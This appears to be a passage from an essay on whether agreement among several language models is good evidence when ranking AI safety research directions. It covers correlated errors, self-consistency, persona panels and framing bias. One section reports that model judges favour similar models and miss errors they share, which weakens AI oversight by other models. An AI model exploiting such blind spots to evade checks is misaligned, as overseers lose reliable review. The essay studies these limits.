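Varying the question can backfire even when the source is biased in this way. Suppose the author asks one model whether direction A passes two demanding tests, such as being neglected and being likely to succeed within two years. A has a 30% chance of passing each test if it is the best direction and a 5% chance otherwise. There is a 50% chance that the model answers accurately, a 25% chance that it says yes to everything, and a 25% chance that it says no to everything. The first yes raises the probability that A is best from 30% to 38%. The second lowers it to 33%, because even the best direction would rarely pass both tests, and two yeses make it more likely that the model says yes to everything.

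This example follows a model from Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, which distinguishes between varying the sources and varying the aspect of the hypothesis that they test. In the paper's comparisons, fully independent sources always gave more support than fully shared ones. Testing different aspects sometimes gave less support than testing the same one, even when the sources were probably reliable. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

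The result also depends on how much a biased source still responds to the truth. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider studies that may be biased towards positive results, for instance because a drug company paid for them, but don't report success every time. Whether to repeat a study or run a different one depends on whether a positive result is more informative from a biased study or an unbiased one and, surprisingly, not on how likely the bias is.

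The reason for the exceptions matters more to the author than the exceptions themselves. Using two models helps her if they have different faults, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that.

### Correlated answers and correlated errors

Defenders of convergence can reply that good judges ought to agree. Dietrich and List use flu to explain how two things can be correlated without influencing each other. Flu can cause a sore throat and a fever, so the symptoms tend to occur together. But once we know that a patient has flu, learning that she has a sore throat doesn't make a fever more likely. Models' answers could be correlated in the same way because the truth influences all of them.

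Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). When they agree, they will be right in 81 of 82 cases. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that models share mistakes. The r in the formula for the effective number is the correlation between errors, so it would be wrong to use the rate of agreement in its place.

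When there are more than two options, it also matters whether the models make the same wrong choice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that asking different models helps when their errors are unrelated, because the wrong answers scatter and the correct one gets the most votes, whereas correlated errors can give a wrong answer the majority. Suppose three models each pick the best of five directions 40% of the time, independently of one another. A unanimous choice is right 83% of the time if their errors are spread evenly over the other four directions, but only 23% of the time if all their errors fall on the same one.

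*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that answers to reworded versions of a question can have high agreement and still be wrong only if the errors concentrate on one particular wrong answer. This was common in the paper's tests. When the most frequent answer was wrong, it typically accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of all the wrong answers.

To distinguish shared knowledge from shared error, researchers need questions with known answers. They can then count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does. Research priorities have no known answers, so the author has to judge how easily her models could have made the same mistake.

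What agreement among models proves depends on what they agree about. Suppose that, without any hint in the prompt, critiques from three models all include the objection that a cited study had 12 participants, not 120. Models without information about the study would be unlikely to produce the same number, so their agreement is good evidence that the number came from a source, though all three could be repeating the same misprint. Models don't need such information to put a well-known research direction at the top of a list.

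### When one model disagrees

When two models disagree, this can show without an answer key that at least one of them is wrong, as in Thelwall's comparison. If they disagree on a share d of questions that each have one right answer, their average error rate is at least d/2, because every disagreement includes at least one error. Agreement sets no minimum or maximum, since two models that always agree could be right every time or wrong every time.

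A dissenting model can make the majority's answer more credible. In the earlier example, A has a 30% chance of being best. Suppose the author thinks it equally likely that her models are independent or that they share a habit of naming A whether or not it is best. If all three name A, its probability rises only to 34%. If two name A and one names something else, it rises to 66%. Models with the habit would all have named A, so the dissent shows that the models are independent, and a two-to-one vote among independent models is fairly strong evidence.

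With these numbers, a split vote is better evidence for A than a unanimous one whenever the chance of a shared habit is above about 5%. The difference is smaller if each model departs from the habit one time in 20, in which case the split vote raises the probability of A to 51% and the unanimous vote raises it to 35%.

In the invented exercise, the article reports only the unanimous result after self-critique. It leaves out Model B's first choice, interpretability, which was the only answer that suggested the models weren't all following the same habit.

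The author should check Model B's answer by repeating the prompt in new conversations. If Model B doesn't choose interpretability again, its first choice was probably noise. If it does, she can ask all three models for their reasons. Their answers may be based on different meanings of "important", in which case she needs a clearer question before she can judge any of them right or wrong. Or Model B's answer may depend on a factual claim that she can check.

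## How often different models make the same errors

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models err on the same exam questions, forecasts, rough estimates and legal problems, all of which have known answers.

### Counting shared errors

On a multiple-choice test, the usual measure is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. If each question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

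This measure fails when there are only two options, because two wrong models then always match. Researchers can instead compare how often both models are wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If each model is wrong on 30% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 9% of them. If they coincide on 20%, the correlation between the errors is

(0.20 − 0.09) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.52

For numerical answers, researchers calculate the correlation between two models' errors across many questions. The correlation is close to 1 if both models guess too high on the same questions and too low on the rest.

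Tempting wrong options raise these figures even if the models are independent. If 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two independent models that both get it wrong will choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54).

A faulty answer key can have an even larger effect. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of four-option questions, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When two models that are each right 60% of the time are both marked wrong, they will have given the same answer 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected by chance. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, the figure is 78%, because on most of those questions both models were right and the key was wrong. Similarly, if a numerical answer in the key is too low by a factor of a thousand, every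 model that gives the right answer will appear to be too high by the same factor.

A tempting option really does lead several models to the same wrong answer, whereas a faulty key only creates the appearance of shared errors.

### Hundreds of models on the same exam

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues, used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. One is run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and most of its questions have ten answer options. The other is Stanford's HELM, where every question has four.

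| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

When both models were wrong, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. Some pairs had an obvious reason to match, such as two Llama models, one built from the other, but others did not. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

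More accurate models had more similar errors. According to the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they share about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Choosing the best model from each of three companies, as in the invented exercise, may therefore mean choosing models with unusually similar errors.

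A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, as the example above shows. So would convincing wrong options, if most of the questions that strong models still miss have one. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task without fixed options, and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, errors correlated at about 0.65, and the correlation was again higher for more accurate models. Of their tasks, this is the closest to judging research directions. But they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If the human rating of a résumé is odd, it adds the same amount to every model's measured error.

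Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. They then calculated

excess = (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate)

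where the rate is the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. The average excess was about 0.14, so a typical pair shares somewhat more errors than the questions alone would explain. The correction has a cost, however. If all 38 models hold the same misconception, the other 36 make the wrong option look tempting and the formula removes it. The excess shows how much two models resemble each other beyond what models in general do, but a user also needs to worry about errors that all of them make.

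Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges overrated models from their own company by an especially large amount, which suggests that self-preference extends to related models.

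Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. Replacing a model's self-critique with a critique by another company's model therefore removes only part of the bias.

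### Forecasts

Setting research priorities involves predicting what will matter, so forecasting may be a better guide than exams. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of models, the three are worth

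3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

independent ones. Some models may have learned outcomes in training, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

The figure of 1.2 fairly indicates how little averaging the three forecasts helps, but it doesn't prove that the models share mistaken beliefs. If three people forecast a hundred tosses of a fair coin and always give heads about a 50% chance, they will all be about 50 percentage points too low when it lands heads and 50 too high when it lands tails. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly, although none of them believes anything false. Part of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that were hard to predict. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but those people were answering different questions.

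Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. People had therefore foreseen much of what the models missed, though they could follow the news while a question was open. Across five subject areas, the community's biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing, but five areas are too few for us to be confident of this.

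### Rough estimates

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee visitors to a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models, most of them small. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's errors on each problem. These averages correlated at 0.83 between models.

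A few problems with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure. Measures that limit their influence, such as rank correlation, give lower values, between 0.64 and 0.67. The models also shared a tendency to guess too close to a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. Removing that trend left correlations between 0.60 and 0.69, so it doesn't fully explain why the models' errors were similar.

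The researchers also checked the answer key and flagged 5.5% of the problems as possibly wrong. Excluding these changed the models' average error per problem by only 5.3%, so a faulty key isn't the main explanation for the shared errors. The remaining explanations are similar training texts and features of the problems themselves, which the experiment could not tell apart. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

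### Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and then took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the overlap, because a single model always matches itself.)

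In a test by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true in comparison with the best model. A user with an answer key would do better to find that model and use it. Someone ranking research priorities has no key and can't be sure which model is best, so a vote may still be a sensible way to avoid relying on a poor one.

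The paper also reports that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infers that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote misses it. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure doesn't show that the models had knowledge the vote failed to use.

The questions themselves caused some of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Matching wrong answers to questions like these are weak evidence that the models misunderstand Colombian law in the same way.

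### When one model agrees with itself

People also treat an answer as more likely to be correct when one model gives it repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected for a course. Models from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family answered each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

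Ding measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 answers to each question that matched the most common one, and compared it with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, so answers that were repeated more often were more likely to be right. The correlation was weaker on GPQA, which has only four options per question, than on AIME.

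The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers on GPQA, but its consistency was the least informative about whether they were correct. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, but the matching answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement made an error only slightly less likely. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, the matching answer was wrong in only 28% of its high-agreement cases.

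The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding therefore reran 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that gpt-4.1 was more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini but no more accurate. These models date from April 2025, but in an exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7, the strongest one showed the same overconfidence. Other researchers report in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) that tools that use consistency to detect errors do worse than chance on wrong answers that a model keeps repeating.

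Agreement between different models is a somewhat stronger test than agreement between repeated answers from one model. Repeating a question leaves all of b in x = v + b + e untouched, but asking different models can average out the part of b that is specific to each model. In the Fermi study, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. (The 0.59 is lower than the 0.83 for averaged answers partly because single answers also vary at random.) At those rates, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers, and one answer from each of thirty models is equivalent to only 1.65.

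### Experts played by one model

Some researchers try to create variety by giving one model several roles. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz gave panel members personas such as malware analyst, threat intelligence analyst and compliance officer. The members revised their estimates after reading an anonymous summary of the panel's views. For a ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz compared the effects of changing the persona and changing the model. The table gives the average difference between estimates, in percentage points.

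| | Before the summary | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

At first, changing the persona made half as much difference as changing the model, and it made almost none after the members had read the summary. In another study, researchers replaced a panel's five specialists with five identical "superforecasters". The panel's estimates moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, while two human panels answering the same questions differed by 16.6 points. When five named experts on such a panel agree, readers may mistake what is mostly one opinion for five.

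Role-played panels can still be accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the panels good evidence about how other AI agents had performed on security tests, the panels predicted another agent's results well. The accuracy came mainly from the evidence, and it largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and tests.

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had gpt-4o-mini play panels of 5 or 15 experts with randomly chosen nationalities, education and experience. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs about the future of generative AI, and economic inequality came up in 11. These themes may have recurred because every run used the same model and the researchers wrote the opening questions. The study didn't compare the themes with later events.

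### Models from different families

Using different models produced a more reliable gain, but a small one. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of them. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' accuracy and hardly at all on how similar their errors were.

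Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 votes per question by polling five open models 25 times each. They tried five ways of combining the votes, including weighting them by the models' stated confidence. None consistently beat a single answer across tests of common sense, factual knowledge, expert knowledge and forecasting. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing.

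Company names are a poor guide to which models will differ. Tieman and Markou tried to measure the difference directly by compressing models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved shows how similar they are. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, the researchers found that excess shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the answers' meaning showed no such trend. This is only an association and explains little of the variation, but it suggests that two models can write lists with different contents and still tend to fail together.

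### Models that confer before answering

Discussion makes models agree much more, without necessarily making them more accurate. In the Fermi study, teams of five copies of one model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. The team's overall error fell by 2.1% compared with a single answer, including the gain from averaging. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Because a software fault showed some teams the wrong numbers, Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about discussion between different models.

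Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested mixed groups of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The results depended mostly on how many members were right at the start. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right settled on the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 members to 24 made no difference. Mixed groups were right on 60% to 66% of the questions, while their best member alone was right on 71% to 77%.

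Hu points out that a filter for keeping helpful changes of mind and blocking harmful ones would have to identify which first answers were right, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. The models' internal signals indicated this only imperfectly. Avoiding a false impression that peers agreed did help. Models abandoned a right answer about 2.2 times as often when their peers unanimously backed a wrong one as when the peers were divided. In these tests the models saw how many peers had chosen an answer but not their reasons, so an exchange of arguments might work better.

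If the author in the invented exercise lets her models discuss their rankings, she should save the lists they wrote beforehand, because only those can count as separate answers. The discussion may still produce objections that she can check.

### From answer keys to research priorities

All the correlations above come from tasks with an answer key or, for the résumés, human ratings. Research priorities have no answer key, so applying a correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 to the author's ranking is an inference, and the true correlation could be higher or lower.

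Models might share more errors about priorities than about law or coffee. Some texts state the answer to a legal question outright, whereas a model asked what matters most in AI safety may have little to go on except what people often write. But questions about priorities also have more possible answers, which could make the models' errors more varied. The five tools that Garry and colleagues compared produced noticeably different agendas for the same disease. Most of the models in these studies are also small or more than a year old. If more accurate models have more similar errors, these studies' figures for shared errors could be too low for the best current models.

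Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how often models agree on questions with no right answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter overall, so the models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. The researchers conclude that shared knowledge can't be the only source of agreement. Models could likewise converge on a research direction because of superficial features of the options, without knowing which is best.

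The author can at least measure how often her own three models make errors together on a related task. She could give them 200 pairs of research ideas whose results came out after the models' training ended, like the pairs that Wen and colleagues used, and ask which idea worked better. Since each question has only two options, she would compare how often two models are both wrong with the product of their error rates. With 200 pairs, the resulting correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.14. The correlation would still apply to choices between methods for solving a problem someone else had picked, but that is closer to her question than anything on the leaderboards.

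## Assumptions that every model takes from the question

Even if the three models in the invented exercise seldom made the same mistakes, they would all still be answering the question the author wrote. She chose the five directions, the word "importance" and the descriptions. These choices and the background assumptions form the frame within which the models answer. Same-frame bias is an error that the answer, the critique and the cross-model check share because they all depend on the same frame.

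The term "same-frame bias" is not standard, and writers on AI safety don't appear to use it. A related term is "framing disparity", which *DeFrame* (2026) introduces for the way a model's fairness scores change with the wording of the test. Existing methods of reducing bias improved the average score across wordings but often failed to reduce the disparity. Researchers can measure framing disparity by comparing two wordings, but same-frame bias stays hidden as long as everyone uses the same one.

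### A list without the best option

Suppose the best use of the next grant is research on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, which is not among the author's five directions. On an invented scale, this research is worth 10, oversight 7, interpretability 6, evaluations 5, control 4 and multi-agent safety 3.

Everything the author can see has then gone well. All three models put oversight first, and it is the best of the five. Model B's self-critique moved oversight from second place to first, which left its list in exactly the right order. But the grant still goes to a direction worth 7 when one worth 10 was available. The loss has two parts:

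loss = (best value anywhere − best value on the list) + (best value on the list − value of the choice)

Here the first part is 3 and the second is 0. Better models, more rounds of critique and more votes can reduce only the second part.

Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of options, doesn't reveal the problem either. Tau between the revised lists of Models A and B is 0.6, based on ten pairs, none of which includes the missing direction. Adding that direction to the author's list would raise tau to 0.73 if both models ranked it first, but lower it to 0.07 if one ranked it first and the other last.

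A critic could point out the omission, but the author asked for a better order, which a model can provide by comparing the five entries with each other. Nothing in the list refers to a sixth direction, and adding one might look like a failure to follow instructions. Suppose a critic mentions a missing option in 5% of cases when a better option is missing from the list, and in 3% of cases when none is. An author who initially saw a 50% chance that something better was missing should lower that estimate only to 49.5% if the critic doesn't mention a missing option.

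### Preferences in the prompt

A prompt can also lead a model to favour one school of research over another. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, tested this in sociology, where researchers from rival paradigms (shared beliefs about which questions, methods and evidence are legitimate) often study the same topics. GPT-4o mini scored articles for quality under different instructions. The larger of the two experiments used 3,940 articles from ten paradigms, arranged in five contrasting pairs.

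Some prompts only asked for a score. Others told the model that it held a certain belief, such as that science can objectively measure social facts, and some of these added that it valued the contrasting belief less. No prompt named a paradigm. For seven of the ten paradigms, articles received their lowest average score when the prompt told the model that it held the contrasting belief and valued the articles' own belief less. In six of those cases, the difference from both the neutral and the sympathetic prompts was too large to attribute to chance.

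Prompts that opposed an article's paradigm lowered its score more than favourable prompts raised it. In the first experiment, a prompt that favoured the article's paradigm raised its score only slightly above the score under a neutral prompt. Marxist sociology and materialist feminism were exceptions, as their scores did not fall when the model was prompted with the contrasting belief.

The experiments used blunt instructions and covered one model and one field. They don't show that GPT-4o mini has a bias of its own, but an author could give a similar instruction without noticing. If she describes her goal as keeping AI systems under human control, her wording probably favors oversight and control over multi-agent safety.

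The model also wrote a short report with each score. In the first experiment, some reports listed an article's fit with a paradigm as a strength, but Thelwall and colleagues found none that gave a poor fit as the reason for a low score. The reasons given were instead a need for deeper theory or clearer evidence of sound methods. Someone who checked only the report would see an ordinary complaint about quality and might look for the fault in the article.

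### Preferences in the training text

A neutral prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, because the models have learned from overlapping texts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using cosine similarity, as Garry and colleagues did for disease priorities. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

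*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For instance, an answer that compared time to a river was still fairly similar to one that compared it to a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between models in *Artificial Hivemind*.

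Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of repeated answers from the same model. Neither study has a human baseline, so they don't show whether people would repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

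Counting ideas avoids the difficulty of interpreting similarity scores. A river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models, and in 80.5% of those from 15 other models. But time was an unusually uniform topic. Across 12 topics, the most common idea on each topic accounted for 48% of the answers that could be classified. Scalable oversight may be a similarly common first choice for AI safety, but we can't conclude that from these experiments.

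Evidence on research ideas is closer to the author's question. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that, across several model families and scientific fields, models' ideas covered a much narrower range than human ideas. The models favoured ideas that combine or synthesise existing work. A pilot study in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found less repetition when a model wrote a research direction tailored to each of 24 researchers. Only four researchers, in two pairs, received overlapping directions. Both pairs worked in the same sub-area, and their directions converged on uncertainty in clinical image analysis, a highly cited theme.

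It is hard to prove that a shared answer comes from the training text. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on the same 172 questions, usually by answering yes where the answer key had no. Fukui attributes the pattern to shared training text. But the key is his own database, and about 44% of the shared errors concern whether a script is "used for religion". A model might reasonably say yes if people have printed a Bible in that script. In that case, the models would agree because the question is unclear, not because of their training text.

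### Training towards approved answers

After a model learns from text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that people approve of or that follow written rules. This further training can make the model give a common answer almost every time. A forum post, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, when asked for a funny joke, all told the one about not trusting atoms because they make up everything. Its author had expected more variety, given the mixture of jokes on the web, and suggests that the later training may be responsible.

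Suppose 30% of the texts on AI safety rank oversight as the top research priority. If three models each picked an answer at random in proportion to those texts, all three would pick oversight 2.7% of the time. If further training raised each model's chance of giving that answer to 95%, all three would pick it 86% of the time, even though neither the literature nor the value of the research had changed.

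Training can remove answers as well. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found much higher refusal rates among models developed in China than among those developed elsewhere. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr's *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2026) tested 30 models for social bias and found that training models to follow instructions mainly made them abstain. Neither study tested questions about research priorities. But if the author wanted to know whether a halt to AI development would do more good than safety research, she would be asking models made by companies that all have a commercial interest in the answer, and adding a fourth company's model would not remove that interest.

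### Charities and careers

The informal Effective Altruism Forum test shows how hard it is to separate these influences, though it covered cause priorities, not research rankings. Eight of ten answers about where to give money put global health first. When the same models were asked which jobs are best, "morally speaking", seven of the ten answers put work on catastrophic AI risk first or second, counting ties.

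One configuration of GPT-5.5 left AI risk out of its answer about money and put it first in its answer about jobs. The two answers may be consistent, because a cause can need people more than donations. Still, someone who asked only about money would have come away with a different priority from someone who asked only about jobs.

Commenters suggested several ways the prompts could have produced the result. One wondered how many people outside effective altruism would use the words "morally speaking" in such a question. The post's author tried a suggested alternative, about which career would make the world a better place, and got similar answers. Others pointed out that Claude receives a user's personal instructions even in a private chat. A commenter then asked the models the money question through a separate service, without those instructions, and saw the same behaviour.

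The pattern also held under some larger changes. Claude and ChatGPT recommended effective global charities alongside Jewish ones when a commenter asked about tzedakah, the Jewish duty to give. Someone who asked in French and Spanish saw little difference from English, though the answers varied between attempts. Three Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) gave similar answers in English, but nobody reported testing them in Chinese.

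The pattern weakened or disappeared in other trials. The author's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, wrote her own version of the money question and got answers with fewer signs of effective altruism. Another commenter wrote to Gemini as a parent who had just taken a child to hospital and wanted to do more for others, and its replies contained nothing resembling effective altruism.

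That last result supports the objection that the models were only giving the usual answer to an unusual question. Models from American and Chinese companies gave similar answers, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to be the explanation, but they could have agreed because the argument is common rather than because it is good. According to an author's note added to the post, the results depended on the prompt more than expected.

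### Human panels have frames too

A defender of model rankings can reply that human experts also share assumptions. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to take power, the direction missing from the author's list.

A forum commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent figures who argued for this priority, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Nobody measured the memos' effect. The organiser partly accepted the objection about selection, which is harder to answer. Another commenter named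 several groups who disagree with the dominant view at the summit, including people who work on multi-agent and social risks. All three of the author's models had ranked multi-agent safety last.

The reply is fair, but the poll also shows why a human panel may be easier to correct. The attendees disagreed widely despite what they had in common, with estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment running from 5% to 95%. One respondent asked in the comments for a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, which they said should get far more resources. The poll also offered a wider range of options than the author's prompt, which listed five kinds of technical research and so couldn't show a preference for other work. When respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields to receive significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.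 Advocacy and policy were near the top.

### Tests that can expose a frame

The author can change one part of the question's framing at a time and see whether oversight stays first. Before showing the models any options, she could describe the grant's purpose and ask them for 20 research directions, in new conversations and with several wordings. She could then add the new directions to her five and have the models compare them in pairs. If a new direction beat oversight whichever was listed first, she could no longer claim that the models consider oversight the top priority.

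Finding nothing new would be weaker evidence, since the models may all overlook the same direction. Asking for originality has a limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for original metaphors, the most effective prompts cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The author should also ask a few people who work outside AI safety, or who think the field has the wrong priorities.

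Next, she could change the criterion. One prompt might ask which direction matters most, another which would gain most from the next million dollars, and a third which would stall without a grant. If oversight came first only for importance, the ranking would not support giving it the next grant. If the order never changed, the models might be ignoring the criterion. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) found this fault in business advice, where models tended to recommend the same fashionable strategies, such as favouring the long term over the short term, whatever a company's circumstances.

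The author can test how well reasons support the ranking by showing the models arguments from a rival school. *MillStone* (2025) gives models human-written arguments on 107 contentious issues, sometimes balanced and sometimes one-sided, and measures how their stance changes. Similarly, the author could show the models a strong case for multi-agent safety by someone who works on it, and a strong case for oversight in a separate conversation. If the models ranked multi-agent safety first in one conversation and oversight first in the other, the ranking would depend mainly on which arguments they had just read. She should supply arguments rather than tell the model to play a member of the rival school, since the sociology experiments suggest that such an instruction can lower the scores by itself.

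She could also plant a worthless option, much as researchers plant errors to test a critic. It might be a plan to renumber the headings in published safety reports, written in the same format and fashionable vocabulary as the other directions. If a model placed it above any serious direction, she should distrust that model's whole ranking. A ranking unrelated to content would still put it last of six about one time in six, so she would need several such options in different positions. Even a model that rejected all of them might fail to flag that a good direction was missing.

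As a last test, the author could have the models rank the directions using only papers published before 2022, then again using current papers. If oversight came first only with the newer papers, she would need to find out what had changed. A new experimental result would be a good reason for the rise. If she found only more claims that oversight is important, the ranking would mostly reflect the field's attention. A current model will still be influenced by later texts in its training data, so a model whose training ended before 2022 would give a cleaner comparison, though it would probably be worse at judging the directions.
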